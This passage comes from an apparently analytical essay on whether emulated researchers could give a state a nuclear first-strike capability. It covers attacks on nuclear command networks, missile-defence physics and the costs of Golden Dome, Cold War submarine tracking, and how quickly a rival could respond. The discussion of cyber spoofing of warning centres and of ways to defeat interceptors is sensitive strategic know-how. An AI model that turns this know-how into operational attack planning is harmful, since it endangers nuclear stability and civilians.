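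There are also fewer command targets than missile targets. Press thinks even the United States probably has only a few dozen critical command sites, compared with hundreds of sites for its missiles, submarines and bombers. Hitting 36 sites with two warheads each would take 72 warheads, about as many as one Russian submarine carries. Smaller nuclear powers have fewer sites and less money to protect them. Some command posts are vehicles or aircraft, but sensors good enough to track mobile missiles could also track these command posts.

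The attacker could delay a launch by jamming or destroying warning satellites, bombing radars, or killing the few people with authority to order it. It could also detonate a nuclear weapon high above the atmosphere to produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that can damage unprotected electronics over a wide area. The rival would know from any of these that an attack had begun. It might not realise this if a cyber attack fed false data to the warning centre or held up messages in a way that looked like an ordinary fault.

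A research lead would therefore probably help most with cyber attack. Emulated programmers could study stolen software and build a copy of the rival's network to practise on, but they could not be sure the copy was accurate. Intruders may lose access when the rival replaces a component, and a trial on the real network could expose the plan. A government would have to start a nuclear war relying on a method it had never used against the real target.

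A conventional bombing campaign could weaken a rival's nuclear command before anyone had decided on a disarming strike, because many countries use the same networks for nuclear and conventional forces. Since 1991, nearly every major American campaign has opened with attacks on radars, military communications and leaders. Press thinks such attacks would be especially dangerous against Russia, Pakistan or North Korea, whose plans for limited nuclear strikes during a conventional war require detailed knowledge of the battlefield. Simple retaliation requires only one short message ordering an attack on targets chosen in advance, and an attacker would have to stop every copy of it.

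### Safeguards against a broken chain of command

The most common safeguard is to send the launch order by several routes. The United States uses landlines, satellites, several radio bands and aircraft, and a crew in the air can launch the silo missiles if the underground control centres no longer respond. If a rival had five independent routes and an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of blocking each, the attacker would block all five only 59 per cent of the time. Faster research could weaken this protection considerably if it revealed software or equipment that all five routes shared, because the attacker would then need to succeed only once.

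Clever software cannot remove the protection that deep bunkers give leaders and commanders. To destroy a bunker, an attacker needs to know exactly where it is and have a weapon powerful enough to reach it through the rock. But the antennas and cables that connect it to the outside are near the surface, and destroying these would cut off the people below, even if they were unharmed.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case an attack cut off its high command, and Russia is thought to have kept it. By most accounts, leaders switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detect nuclear explosions and it loses contact with the high command, a small crew in a protected bunker can launch rockets that broadcast firing orders as they fly over the country. The missiles at Yurya that carry transmitters instead of warheads are probably these rockets. It is unclear whether Perimeter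 can also work without the crew's decision.

Perimeter makes killing Russia's leaders first much less useful, because its crew can order a retaliatory launch without them. If submarine missiles struck Moscow after 10 minutes and land-based missiles fired at the same time took 30 to reach the silos, the crew would have 20 minutes to act. An attacker could bomb the known sites of the rockets that broadcast the launch order, jam the broadcast, or send false signals that the high command was still in contact. Faster research might improve the jamming and deception, but the attacker could not test either against the real system and might not know whether it was switched on.

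Each new British prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines with orders on whether to retaliate if an attack destroys the government. The contents are secret, and the commander may open the letter only after concluding that such an attack has happened. The crew can fire without a code from shore. Jamming cannot stop an order that is already in the submarine's safe, so the attacker must find the submarine or persuade its commander that Britain still has a government.

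Any nuclear state could go further and authorize officers in advance to fire under stated conditions, which is called pre-delegation. President Eisenhower did so for some American commanders in the 1950s. If officers already had the physical means to launch, a government that feared an attack could arrange this within hours, without new equipment. Press notes that dispersing weapons protects them from an attack on the leadership only if the ability to launch is dispersed as well. Pre-delegation increases the risk that someone fires without orders. But once officers have both the means and the authority to launch, cutting them off from the capital no longer prevents retaliation, and may trigger it if loss of contact is one of the stated conditions.

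## Could missile defence stop the missiles that survive?

Missile defence means destroying a missile or its warhead in flight. The United States has 44 interceptors built to stop long-range missiles. Each is a rocket carrying a kill vehicle, a homing device that destroys a warhead by colliding with it. Russia has about 1,596 warheads on ballistic missiles, so the 44 interceptors would make almost no difference against its intact force. After a disarming strike, the interceptors would have to stop only the missiles that survived, perhaps a few from silos that the strike missed or those aboard one submarine.

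The required quality depends on the size of that remnant. If 100 warheads survive and the defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each, ten arrive on average. For a 95 per cent chance that none arrives, the chance *p* of stopping each warhead must satisfy

$$p^{100} \geq 0.95,$$

which means stopping each with a probability of about 99.95 per cent. The American interceptors have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests, or 55 per cent. If every shot is independent, ten shots leave a warhead with a 0.45¹⁰ chance of getting through, about 0.03 per cent, while nine shots are not quite enough. Stopping 100 warheads would therefore take 1,000 interceptors. The table repeats the calculation for other remnants, always for a 95 per cent chance that nothing arrives.

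| Surviving warheads | Shots at each | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 20 | 8 | 160 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,596 (no first strike) | 13 | 20,748 |

The existing 44 interceptors could already stop six warheads under the table's assumptions, which are that the defence can recognise every warhead and that no two shots fail for the same reason. If the sensors have a 1 per cent chance of mistaking each warhead for debris, the chance of stopping all 100 warheads in an attack is at most 37 per cent, however many interceptors the defence fires.

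Using several different kinds of defence could reduce the risk that they all fail for the same reason. To stop 99.95 per cent of warheads overall, three independent layers would each need to stop 92 per cent of those that reach them, and four layers would each need to stop 85 per cent. Those rates for individual layers sound attainable, and engineers could at least test for them. They could not test for the overall rate directly, because establishing it with 95 per cent confidence would take about 6,000 successes in a row, and each American interception test costs $200 million to $300 million.

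### Boost, midcourse and terminal defence

A long-range missile can be intercepted while its engines burn (the boost phase), while its warheads coast through space (midcourse) or as they fall through the atmosphere (the terminal phase). The fullest recent public study of all three is the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), co-chaired by Laura Grego, a physicist at MIT and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Her group concluded that the United States has little ability to stop one North Korean missile, or ten fired in quick succession, and that this will probably remain true for 15 years. The group did not assess defence against the larger and more advanced Russian and Chinese forces, but ten missiles is about the number that might survive a fairly successful disarming strike.

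The boost phase lasts three to five minutes. The missile's bright exhaust makes it easy to detect, and one hit can stop all its warheads and decoys because it has not yet released them, although a live warhead may fall on a country along the route. Interception is difficult because an interceptor based on land, on a ship or on an aircraft usually has to start at least 500 kilometres from the point of interception, and the missile is accelerating away from it.

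Grego and her colleagues modelled two North Korean missiles launched from the north of the country towards Boston. The Hwasong-15 burns liquid fuel for 289 seconds. Even a very fast interceptor, fired without any pause for a decision, could reach it in time only from a narrow strip of sea off the coast. The Hwasong-18 burns solid fuel for about 170 seconds, and no interceptor based at a safe distance could reach it in time. North Korea is small and has sea on two sides, whereas silos in central Russia or western China are much farther from anywhere on land or at sea that American interceptors could wait, so the interceptors would have to be in orbit.

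Midcourse flight from North Korea to the United States lasts 20 to 30 minutes, long enough for more than one interception attempt, but decoys make it hard to pick out the warhead. There is no air in space to slow light objects down, so a balloon of metal-coated plastic follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The rival can also put the warhead inside a balloon, so that the defence sees a cloud of balloons, only one of which holds a warhead. According to Grego's 2016 work on the American system, which the physicists cite, a kill vehicle's infrared sensor first picks up the objects as points of light about a minute before impact and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds, which leaves little time to choose between them.

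Emulated researchers might find faint differences in temperature or motion that distinguish a warhead from a decoy. The rival's engineers would try to remove those differences, and they could test some kinds of decoy balloon on the ground, out of sight of satellites. The leading state might therefore have to write its recognition software without data on the objects it has to recognise.

Better engineering could more easily reduce the interceptors' ordinary failures. The United States fielded most of the interceptors before their design had passed an interception test, and the kill vehicles have suffered from poor quality control. But 55 per cent is probably too high an estimate of their success rate in wartime, because the tests were scripted. Only two used targets with intercontinental range, and none involved several attacking missiles at once. When testers included decoys, they made them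 much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the kill vehicle to use this difference to tell them apart. Operators expect to fire four or five interceptors at each object they cannot identify, so a single missile carrying a warhead and nine good decoys could use up all 44.

In the terminal phase, below an altitude of about 100 kilometres, air resistance slows the balloons and exposes the warhead. Less than a minute then remains, so the interceptors must be close to the target. The American THAAD system has a range of up to 200 kilometres, but it was designed to protect areas the size of a military base from slower, shorter-range missiles, and would need a much faster interceptor to be useful here. The rival can also choose its target after seeing where the batteries are. If ten warheads survive and the leading state wants to protect 100 cities, it needs enough interceptors at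 each city to stop all ten. In total, that is as many as it would need to defend a single site against 1,000 warheads.

Defences against shorter-range missiles have done better. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, roughly half of which failed on their own. American and Israeli defences, which had advance warning, seem to have stopped 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* says such successes are not evidence that a national defence against intercontinental missiles would work, and the physics supports this. Iran's missiles travelled at about three kilometres a second, while intercontinental missiles from Russia or China would exceed seven. Several of the Israeli interceptors also work inside the atmosphere, where decoy balloons are useless. The Iranian missiles that got through did little damage,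 largely because they were aimed at targets that are hard to damage, such as air bases, but one nuclear warhead reaching a city would have been a catastrophe.

The SM-3 IIA, an interceptor carried on American warships, is more worrying for China. In 2020 one destroyed a target with intercontinental range, though under favourable conditions and after the ship had moved to a better position. The Navy could deploy hundreds, and the American Physical Society observes that the total number of interceptors would then far exceed the number of Chinese missiles expected to survive an American first strike. Decoys would fool these interceptors as easily as they would fool the 44, but a cautious Chinese planner could not count on that.

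### Why most orbiting interceptors are out of reach

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, so it cannot stay above a launch site. It is in range only if it is passing within a few hundred kilometres when the missile is fired.

The timetable for a Hwasong-18 shows how short that range is. Sensors need about 30 seconds to detect the launch and another 15 to work out where to aim. The interceptor must hit within 165 seconds of launch, so it has two minutes to get there. If it accelerates at ten times the force of gravity to four kilometres a second, it covers roughly 400 kilometres. Let its orbit carry it over all the latitudes between 45 degrees north and 45 degrees south, an area of about 360 million square kilometres. The share of that area within its reach is

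$$\frac{\pi \times 400^2}{360{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{700}.$$

On average, then, only one interceptor in every 700 is close enough. The physicists' estimate of at least 1,600 for one Hwasong-18 is higher because a defence needs an interceptor in range at every moment, including when the satellites are badly spaced.

The figure of 1,600 generously assumes that every interceptor works, the system fires almost automatically, and nobody tries to protect Alaska or the northernmost American cities. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision raises the number to 3,600. A Hwasong-15 burns for longer than a Hwasong-18, which lets an interceptor travel about twice as far and cover four times the area, so 400 are enough instead of 1,600. Missiles launched together each need their own interceptor, so stopping ten Hwasong-18s fired at once would take about 16,000 interceptors, or 36,000 with 30 seconds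 to decide.

Fast emulations could help with this problem more than with most others in missile defence. An emulated officer running at five times human speed could do 30 seconds of thinking in six, which would make most of the extra satellites unnecessary. The government would still have to let that officer fire over another country before any biological leader knew of the launch, and the officer might fire by mistake. Better software could also calculate where to aim faster. By the same arithmetic, saving 15 seconds would let each interceptor travel another 60 kilometres and reduce the number needed by about a quarter. Neither improvement removes the need for well over a thousand satellites for each missile.

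### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the United States against every kind of missile attack, from major powers as well as small ones, in a programme now called Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system of the kind Trump ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says Golden Dome will cost $185 billion over ten years.

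The two figures describe different systems. The Pentagon has not published its design, so the budget analysts had to assume one, with one layer of interceptors in space and three layers on the surface. Guetlein replied that outside groups simply multiply the price of older equipment, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* cites another independent estimate, by Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, that ranges from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion.

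Space-based interceptors account for about 60 per cent of the $1.2 trillion. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the reasoning. Firing two shots at each of ten missiles requires 20 interceptors in range, and keeping 20 in range takes 7,800 in orbit. They must orbit at 300 to 500 kilometres, where the thin air drags them down within about five years, so the United States would have to buy some 30,000 over two decades, at an average of $22 million each. Launch makes up less than 5 per cent of the total, whereas in figures the US National Academies published in 2012 it made up about 40 per cent of the cost of putting such interceptors in orbit.

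Guetlein told Congress in April 2026 that the interceptors in space might be left out of the final design because of their cost, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). The rest of the plan has become more modest too. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that a first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing equipment to defend against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a small nuclear power. A second stage, due by 2035, will add lasers and other technology still in development. Congress has funded part of the plan, but the Senate majority leader said in September that a further $18 billion was unlikely to pass.

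Testing has only begun. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) describes the programme's first large trials, which concentrated on command software and the links between sensors and weapons. In August Guetlein announced that all 12 companies competing to build interceptors in space had passed ground tests. But in late November CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* said that officials had removed five companies from parts of the competition for poor results at that milestone. Flight tests are due to start in 2027.

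The budget analysts say their $1.2 trillion system could not stop a large Russian or Chinese attack. That is a fair objection to relying on it against a full attack, but a leading state would use it after a disarming strike. A system that can engage ten missiles at once would do poorly against 324 Russian land-based missiles, but fairly well if only ten survived.

### Could cheap research reverse the cost-exchange ratio?

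The cost-exchange ratio is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends. If a rival can add a missile for $20 million and the leading state must spend $200 million to stop it, the ratio is ten to one in the rival's favour. An equally rich rival can then defeat the defence by building more missiles.

The American Physical Society estimates that defending against a missile with interceptors in space costs about 1,000 times as much as the missile, assuming a missile costs $20 million. The later budget estimate gives a similar ratio. If 7,800 satellites can engage ten missiles, each additional missile requires 780 more satellites. At $22 million each, those satellites cost about $17 billion, or 860 times the price of the missile.

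In pimpale's essay on counterforce, AI-assisted research makes space hardware so cheap that a superpower could buy about 100,000 orbiting interceptors and thousands of ground-based ones within a normal military budget. At $22 million each, the 100,000 orbiting interceptors would cost $2.2 trillion, and replacing a fifth of them each year would cost another $440 billion. The tenfold price reduction discussed earlier would cut the annual replacement cost to $44 billion, which the United States or China could afford. A two- or threefold reduction, which the evidence supports better, would cut it to between $150 billion and $220 billion.

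SpaceX's Starlink satellites are a precedent for the larger reduction. The company planned to build and launch 12,000 of them for about $3 million per tonne. The physicists assume that an interceptor and its housing in orbit weigh 600 kilograms, so at Starlink's price each would cost less than $2 million. That saving would come from mass production, which doesn't require emulated engineers. The physicists answer that no Pentagon programme has achieved such savings, and that cheap commercial satellites are often less reliable. An interceptor also needs a rocket, a homing sensor and thrusters that still work after years in orbit.

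A first strike changes the ratio more than cheap hardware does. If the strike destroys 95 per cent of the rival's missiles, the rival must build 20 to have one more survivor, which costs $400 million instead of $20 million. The table shows the effect on the ratio if ground-based interceptors cost $70 million each, their present price, and the defence fires ten at every object.

| Type of defence | Cost of stopping one more missile | Ratio without a first strike | Ratio after a 95 per cent strike | The same, with interceptors ten times cheaper |
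|---|---|---|---|---|
| In space | $17 billion | 860 | 43 | 4.3 |
| On the ground, no decoys | $700 million | 35 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| On the ground, nine decoys per warhead | $7 billion | 350 | 18 | 1.8 |

Only the ground-based defence without decoys favours the leading state, and only if the first strike is excellent and costs fall tenfold. Adding nine balloons per warhead reverses that result for a tiny fraction of the price of a missile. The rival's costs should also include warheads, launchers and crews, which would lower all the ratios. However, a rival would buy the missiles most likely to survive, and for those on a submarine that the leading state cannot find, the relevant column is the one without a first strike.

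A cost ratio above one does not rule out missile defence if the leading state is much richer. A country with ten times its rival's military budget can sustain a ratio of four to one, but not 43 to one for long unless the rival has stopped adding warheads. How fast the rival could add them is a separate problem.

### Salvos and attacks on the defence

Suppose the leading state has bought all 100,000 interceptors and one Russian submarine survives, with 16 solid-fuel missiles carrying four warheads each. A crew that expects orbiting interceptors would fire as fast as it could, because waiting several minutes between launches would let new interceptors move into range and allow the defence to deal with the missiles one at a time.

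The physicists estimate that 1,600 interceptors are needed for each solid-fuel missile, which would put about 60 in range, or nearly four for each of the 16 missiles. If each shot has a 55 per cent chance of success, a missile has a 4 per cent chance of escaping four shots. The chance of stopping all 16 is then about one in two, and on average two or three warheads would reach the defences on the ground. No country has ever had a defence that good, but the leading state would still have a serious chance of losing a city to one submarine. If officers took 30 seconds to decide, about four missiles would escape, carrying 16 warheads. The satellites would also need orbits that reach much farther north than 45 degrees, because Russian submarines patrol in the Arctic.

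The rival could make interception harder with missiles that burn faster or turn while their engines are firing, or with cheap rockets that carry no warhead and draw interceptors away. Balloon decoys don't help in the boost phase because the missile has not released them yet.

A rival could attack the satellites. ETV Bharat's *Pentagon Says China Recently Tested Space Weapon* (2026) reports that in October China tested an orbiting weapon that can attack another satellite with a projectile. To launch safely, a rival would only have to destroy the 60 or so interceptors in range at the time, out of 100,000. Others would replace them within about 200 seconds, but a missile like the Hwasong-18 has finished burning by then. Timing such an attack precisely would be very difficult for a country that has just lost most of its forces and perhaps its command network. The rival would find it much easier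 to shoot at the first few hundred interceptors as they go into orbit, years before any war.

One surviving warhead can also protect the others. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would leave a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, and the long-range radars that track incoming warheads could not follow anything inside or behind it. The infrared sensors on the kill vehicles might be unable to see warheads against the glow. A submarine crew with 64 warheads could easily spare one. Radars on the ground are few and fixed, and a surviving cruise missile or saboteur could destroy one with ordinary explosives.

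### Delivery that avoids missile defence

Interceptors in space and above the atmosphere are useful only against weapons that fly that high. A cruise missile flies close to the ground like a small aircraft, and CBO's *National Cruise Missile Defense* calls the existing American defences against ballistic missiles ill-suited to stopping it. Because the curve of the Earth blocks radar, a radar on a 30-metre mast can detect a missile flying at 100 metres only within about 60 kilometres, about four minutes before it arrives. Covering a whole country would take a dense network of radars or aircraft constantly on patrol. Submarines and bombers can carry cruise missiles, and merchant ships could too.

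Russia has designed several weapons to get round American defences. The Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a very long range. The Poseidon is a nuclear-powered undersea drone that can carry a nuclear weapon across an ocean to a coastal city. It would take days to arrive, but retaliation does not have to be quick. The leading state would have to destroy the drone before launch or find it with sonar, which has great trouble finding submarines. Russia and China also have glide vehicles, which leave the missile early and manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere, too low for interceptors that work only in space. In 2021 China reportedly sent one partly round the world on an orbital path, which could let a warhead approach from a direction American radars don't face.

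A defence built to stop ballistic missiles doesn't stop weapons such as bombers and seagoing drones, so the leading state has to find every one of them beforehand or build a second kind of defence. But these weapons only help a rival if they survive a surprise attack, and bombers on known airfields and drones in port are as easy to destroy as anything else in the arsenal.

No interceptor can stop a nuclear weapon already hidden in the target country, for example in a warehouse or a shipping container. Such a weapon would survive any attack on the rival's territory, and the rival's agents could detonate it without crossing a border. No state is publicly known to have hidden one abroad for this purpose, and there are good reasons not to. The rival's government would have to trust a few people far from its control with a nuclear weapon for years, and its discovery in peacetime could start the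 war it was meant to prevent. The weapon would also deter the leading state only if that state knew or suspected it was there, and a state with thousands of emulated investigators would then start looking for it.

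## Could the threatened state repair its deterrent in time?

A leading state would need years to build the satellites, drones and interceptors for a disarming strike, and its rival could use those years to change its own forces. Let *B* be the time the leading state takes to design, build and deploy what it needs. Let *N* be the time before the rival notices the danger and decides to act, and *R* the time its response takes. The rival repairs its deterrent in time if

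$$N + R < B.$$

Emulated researchers would shorten *B*, mainly by speeding up design, and secrecy would lengthen *N*. The rival has most control over *R*, because it can choose among responses that take anywhere from days to a decade. The table ranks these responses for a hypothetical programme in which *B* is four years. The times are rough estimates.

| Response | Time needed | Technical demand | Latest useful start |
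|---|---|---|---|
| Sending submarines to sea, dispersing launchers and bombers, adopting launch on warning | hours to days | none, if the forces and warning sensors exist | the last week |
| Putting stored warheads on existing missiles | weeks to months | low | early in the fourth year |
| Netting, decoys and new driving routines | months | low to moderate | the middle of the fourth year |
| More silos, launchers and warheads of existing types | two to five years | moderate | the second year, or too late |
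| A new class of submarine | ten years or more | high | years before the programme begins |

China has the most to gain from deploying stored warheads. By estimates for early 2026, nearly 590 of its 620 warheads are in storage, so it could multiply the number ready to fire without making any new ones.

Building takes much longer, even with familiar designs. China began digging its three new silo fields around 2020 and took about five years to load the first hundred or so missiles. Submarines take even longer. Stefanick notes that a new class of missile submarine has been the US Navy's top priority since 2013, and the first boat has not yet gone on patrol.

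A rival cannot rely on the fastest measures for long. Submarines need maintenance, crews tire and heavy launchers break down on rough roads. The rival would have to use dispersal and decoys to protect itself while it built something more durable.

### How the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines

The Cold War at sea is the best historical test of how quickly a state can re-hide forces that an opponent has learned to find. From the 1950s the United States laid a network of seabed hydrophones called SOSUS, which picked up the steady tones of submarines' propellers and machinery. In 1961 the network tracked the *George Washington*, an American missile submarine on one of its first patrols, across the Atlantic to Britain. In July 1962 a station off Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine thousands of kilometres away, as it passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

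Early Soviet missile submarines also had to make long journeys between their bases and their patrol areas, according to a Russian reference work quoted in *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS* (Rule, 2013). The last class with this problem was the Yankee, which entered service in 1967 with missiles that could fly only about 2,400 kilometres. Its crews had to cross the Atlantic or the Pacific to threaten American cities, and American attack submarines could find them on the way. According to the blog post *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015), American submarines at one time followed most Yankees and could have stopped them from firing.

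The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that American intelligence became good at tracking both submarines and mobile missiles, during the Cold War and after it, and that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most experts believed. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises their use of primary sources on SOSUS, intercepted radio signals and other programmes. But he expects sceptics to object to how often the argument relies on words such as "likely", "could have" and "suggestive".

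That objection matters for a disarming strike. A record of successful pursuits shows only that the US Navy often knew where particular boats were. The public evidence cannot settle whether the Navy ever knew where all of them were at the same moment, with a weapon close to each.

Pimpale's essay on counterforce describes a secret 1983 American study, which found that under generous assumptions the accurate new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. By then the Soviet Union had begun to make its submarines much harder to reach.

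### How the Soviet Union hid its submarines again

According to *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war*, the American advantage depended on Soviet boats staying fairly noisy, their commanders not knowing how often they were being followed, and the boats continuing to patrol in the open sea. By the mid-1980s, none of these conditions still held.

The Soviet Union began by changing where its submarines patrolled. At the end of 1972 its navy received the first Delta-class submarine, whose missiles could fly about 7,800 kilometres. A Delta could hit the United States from the Barents Sea, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect it, without passing the SOSUS stations farther south. The U.S. Naval Institute (1985) reported that Admiral James Watkins, then head of the US Navy, expected the Soviet Union to keep its missile submarines under the Arctic ice as a secure reserve.

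Espionage ended Soviet ignorance. John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, sold the Soviet Union secrets about submarine operations and SOSUS from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985. The Naval Submarine League's *Innovation in the U.S. Navy’s Silent Cold War Struggle with Soviet Submarine*, a book review, describes his spy ring and the Japanese company Toshiba's sale of advanced milling machines to the Soviet Union as major blows to American tracking. Such machines can cut propellers precisely enough to make them quieter.

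Quieter boats followed in the early 1980s. The War Horse reports that the Sierra class and an improved version of the Victor III were much harder to track and could be tracked only at shorter ranges. Both were attack submarines, so they are only indirect evidence about the missile boats, but the same navy could apply the same quieting methods to both. The book under review, *The Third Battle* (2000) by the defence analyst Owen Cote, uses similar dates. It calls the years from 1960 to 1980 the "happy time" for American submarine hunters and the following decade one of "acoustic parity".

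Under its 1986 Maritime Strategy, the United States still planned to send attack submarines into the protected waters to threaten Soviet missile boats throughout a war. It had 50 attack submarines in 2022, compared with the 96 that Stefanick counts for this and other tasks in 1985. The protected waters therefore did not make the Soviet boats safe in every circumstance, but they meant that the United States would have to fight a battle the Soviet Union would notice instead of pursuing the boats quietly in peacetime.

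The Soviet Union got longer-range missiles about five years after its first Yankee submarine, and much quieter submarines after about fifteen. Neither change would have come in time if the United States had been able to complete every other part of a disarming strike in two to five years. Earlier warning would not have helped much, because Walker was supplying secrets to the Soviets from the late 1960s and the quieter submarines still took more than a decade. In the meantime, the Soviet Union depended on its silo-based missiles and on the American fear that some of its submarines would escape. The comparison is imperfect, because the Soviet Navy would probably have wanted longer-range missiles even if nobody had followed its submarines. But it suggests that a rival whose submarines can suddenly be detected should not expect new ones to solve the problem in time.

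### The 2006 prediction that Russia could be disarmed

After the Cold War, the Russian arsenal shrank and much of it decayed. By the early 2000s, Russian missile submarines made about two patrols a year, down from roughly 60 in 1990, so on many days none was at sea. Lieber and Press (2006) concluded in *The End of MAD?* that the United States was close to "nuclear primacy", the ability to disarm Russia or China with a first strike. MAD is mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

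Their evidence was a model of what would survive an American attack on Russia. According to a summary quoted in Mother Jones (2006), the model assumed that American weapons would be much less accurate and reliable than planners should expect. The simulated attack still destroyed the whole Russian arsenal. The Russian analyst Pavel Podvig stresses in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006) that this meant every long-range launcher.

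The model used cautious assumptions about the weapons but assumed complete surprise. In their reply to the analysis, Blair and Yali (2006) describe the modelled strike as a surprise attack. Losing surprise would damage such a plan far more than less accurate warheads would. Even Pimpale, who thinks a research lead could make a disarming strike possible, says the 2006 paper behind the model makes several optimistic assumptions.

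The objections from American officials and strategists were instead about intent. Peter Flory, an assistant secretary of defence, denied that the United States deliberately gave its weapons the ability to disarm an opponent. Keith Payne, a nuclear strategist, argued that it had never treated a pre-emptive first strike as a legitimate option. Podvig, who also criticises the thesis, says in *Nuclear primacy again* (2006) that Lieber and Press answered both men well, because a capability can exist whatever its owner intends.

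Lieber and Press predicted in *Foreign Affairs* that American primacy would last for many years unless Washington changed its policies or Russia and China enlarged their forces and made them readier to fire (reproduced in the blog post *Nuclear primacy*, 2006). Both countries have since done so. Russia has put the quieter Borei-class submarines into service, built new mobile missiles and developed weapons meant to evade missile defences. In 2006 China had about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States, all in fixed positions. It now has three large silo fields, many mobile launchers and submarines on nearly continuous patrol.

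CNAS's *Long Shadows* (2022) still described Russia as the only nuclear equal of the United States. The 2006 warning therefore described a peacetime weakness reasonably well but was a poor guide to how long it would last. But the recovery took ten to twenty years, and both countries had that long only because the United States never tried to build everything a disarming strike would need. A state with a research lead might not give them that much time.

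### Does deterrence only buy time?

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear deterrence has lasted partly because weapons improved slowly. In its hypothetical example, the United States acquires a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relies on bombers and has no nuclear submarines. Both sides would have been tempted to strike first, the United States to act before the Soviet Union could diversify and the Soviet Union to preempt that attack. In reality, each side saw new weapons arrive piece by piece and had time to adapt.

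On this view, a rival's existing arsenal gives it time because the leading state cannot be sure that a first strike would work. The rival can use that time to protect its arsenal better, which renews the uncertainty and gives it more time. The cycle continues until innovation slows. China could sustain it because it has an advanced AI industry, whereas Russia has almost none and would eventually fall too far behind. The smaller nuclear powers would fall behind sooner. The argument is about AI, but it applies equally to emulated researchers because it depends only on who can do research fast enough to keep up.

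The argument is most convincing for countermeasures that work by deception. A rival needs advanced researchers to test its decoys against recognition software like the attacker's. Without them, it may keep using decoys that the attacker learned to recognise a year earlier. The submarine contest had the same imbalance. The US Navy could find out how noisy its boats were by tracking them with its own hydrophones, while the Soviet Union needed a spy to learn how well those hydrophones tracked Soviet boats.

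Other simple measures depend much less on keeping up technologically. A tunnel hides a launcher from satellites even if its builders know nothing about the software examining the pictures. Giving officers permission to fire and keeping more submarines at sea take no research. Russia already has several ways to retaliate without orders from Moscow. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* acknowledges that camouflage and decoys are cheap, but it underestimates how much a country can achieve by using more of its old technology. Its claim about Russia rests partly on the expectation that Russia will become too poor to maintain its forces. That would take decades rather than the few years a disarming strike requires.

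Pimpale agrees that a larger arsenal would protect a rival at first, but expects that protection to fail later because the leading state could add weapons more cheaply than the rival could add targets. Empty silos are a useful test of this claim because they need only digging and concrete. Suppose a missile with four warheads costs $20 million and the attacker aims two warheads at every silo. The attacker then spends $10 million per silo, whether or not the silo holds a missile. If the rival can build a convincing empty silo for an invented price of $5 million, the attacker must spend two dollars for every dollar the rival spends. If the attacker's costs fell to a third, it would spend about $3.3 million per silo, less than the rival spends to build one.

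Pimpale's argument could therefore hold even with the modest savings his evidence supports. However, the $20 million excludes the warheads, which need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and faster design work would do little to make these materials cheaper. The calculation also does not apply to a submarine the attacker cannot find, because extra warheads are no use without a target.

### Two to five years

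The essay on counterforce estimates that a usable first-strike capability would take two to five years, but it does not derive this range from the schedules of the separate programmes. Its whole plan depends on missile defence, which it expects to take three to five years alone. Two years is therefore too short unless the leading state has started building before it gains its lead.

Even five years looks fast for putting up the essay's 100,000 interceptors. Starlink had about 5,800 working satellites in April 2024, five years after SpaceX began launching them in large numbers. The leading state would need about 17 times as many in the same period, each carrying a rocket and a homing sensor. Pimpale himself expects production and launch rates to limit the speed of deployment, partly because much of what factory workers know about making things reliably has never been written down. Emulations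 of experienced production engineers would have some of that knowledge, which may be an advantage over AI, but they would still need factories and launch pads.

If the leading state takes five years and the rival notices in the first, the rival has four years to respond. That is enough for every measure in the table except a new class of submarine, and barely enough for a large number of new silos. If the leading state takes two years and the rival notices after 18 months, the rival has six months, which is enough only for dispersal, stored warheads and some decoys.

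Secrecy therefore matters as much as speed, but the leading state cannot hide all parts of the plan equally well. It could install better sonar software or prepare a cyber attack without the rival noticing. Pimpale concedes, however, that interceptors in orbit are hard to disguise as anything else and that building them on this scale would be extremely visible. Building the missile defence first would give the rival years of warning, so a leading state that wants complete surprise may have to attack without most of it. It must then find and destroy almost every weapon.

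A rival could also respond before identifying the secret weapon. A large emulated workforce would occupy data centres visible to satellites, although the rival would not know what the researchers inside were working on. It could decide that any lead of that size was dangerous and start digging silos or keeping more submarines at sea. This would cost money and might prove unnecessary, but *N* would then begin with the research lead rather than with the first suspicious satellite.

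Pimpale replies that the leading state can answer each countermeasure faster than the rival can invent the next one. This is plausible when the answer is software. For example, if launcher crews change their routines, emulated analysts might learn the new pattern from a few weeks of images. But the rival often has the advantage when the answer requires new hardware. A crew can put up wire mesh in a day, while a satellite that could see through or around it might take years to build and launch. The leading state would also need its answers to all the countermeasures to work at the same time on the day it attacked.

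### What fear of a disarming strike does

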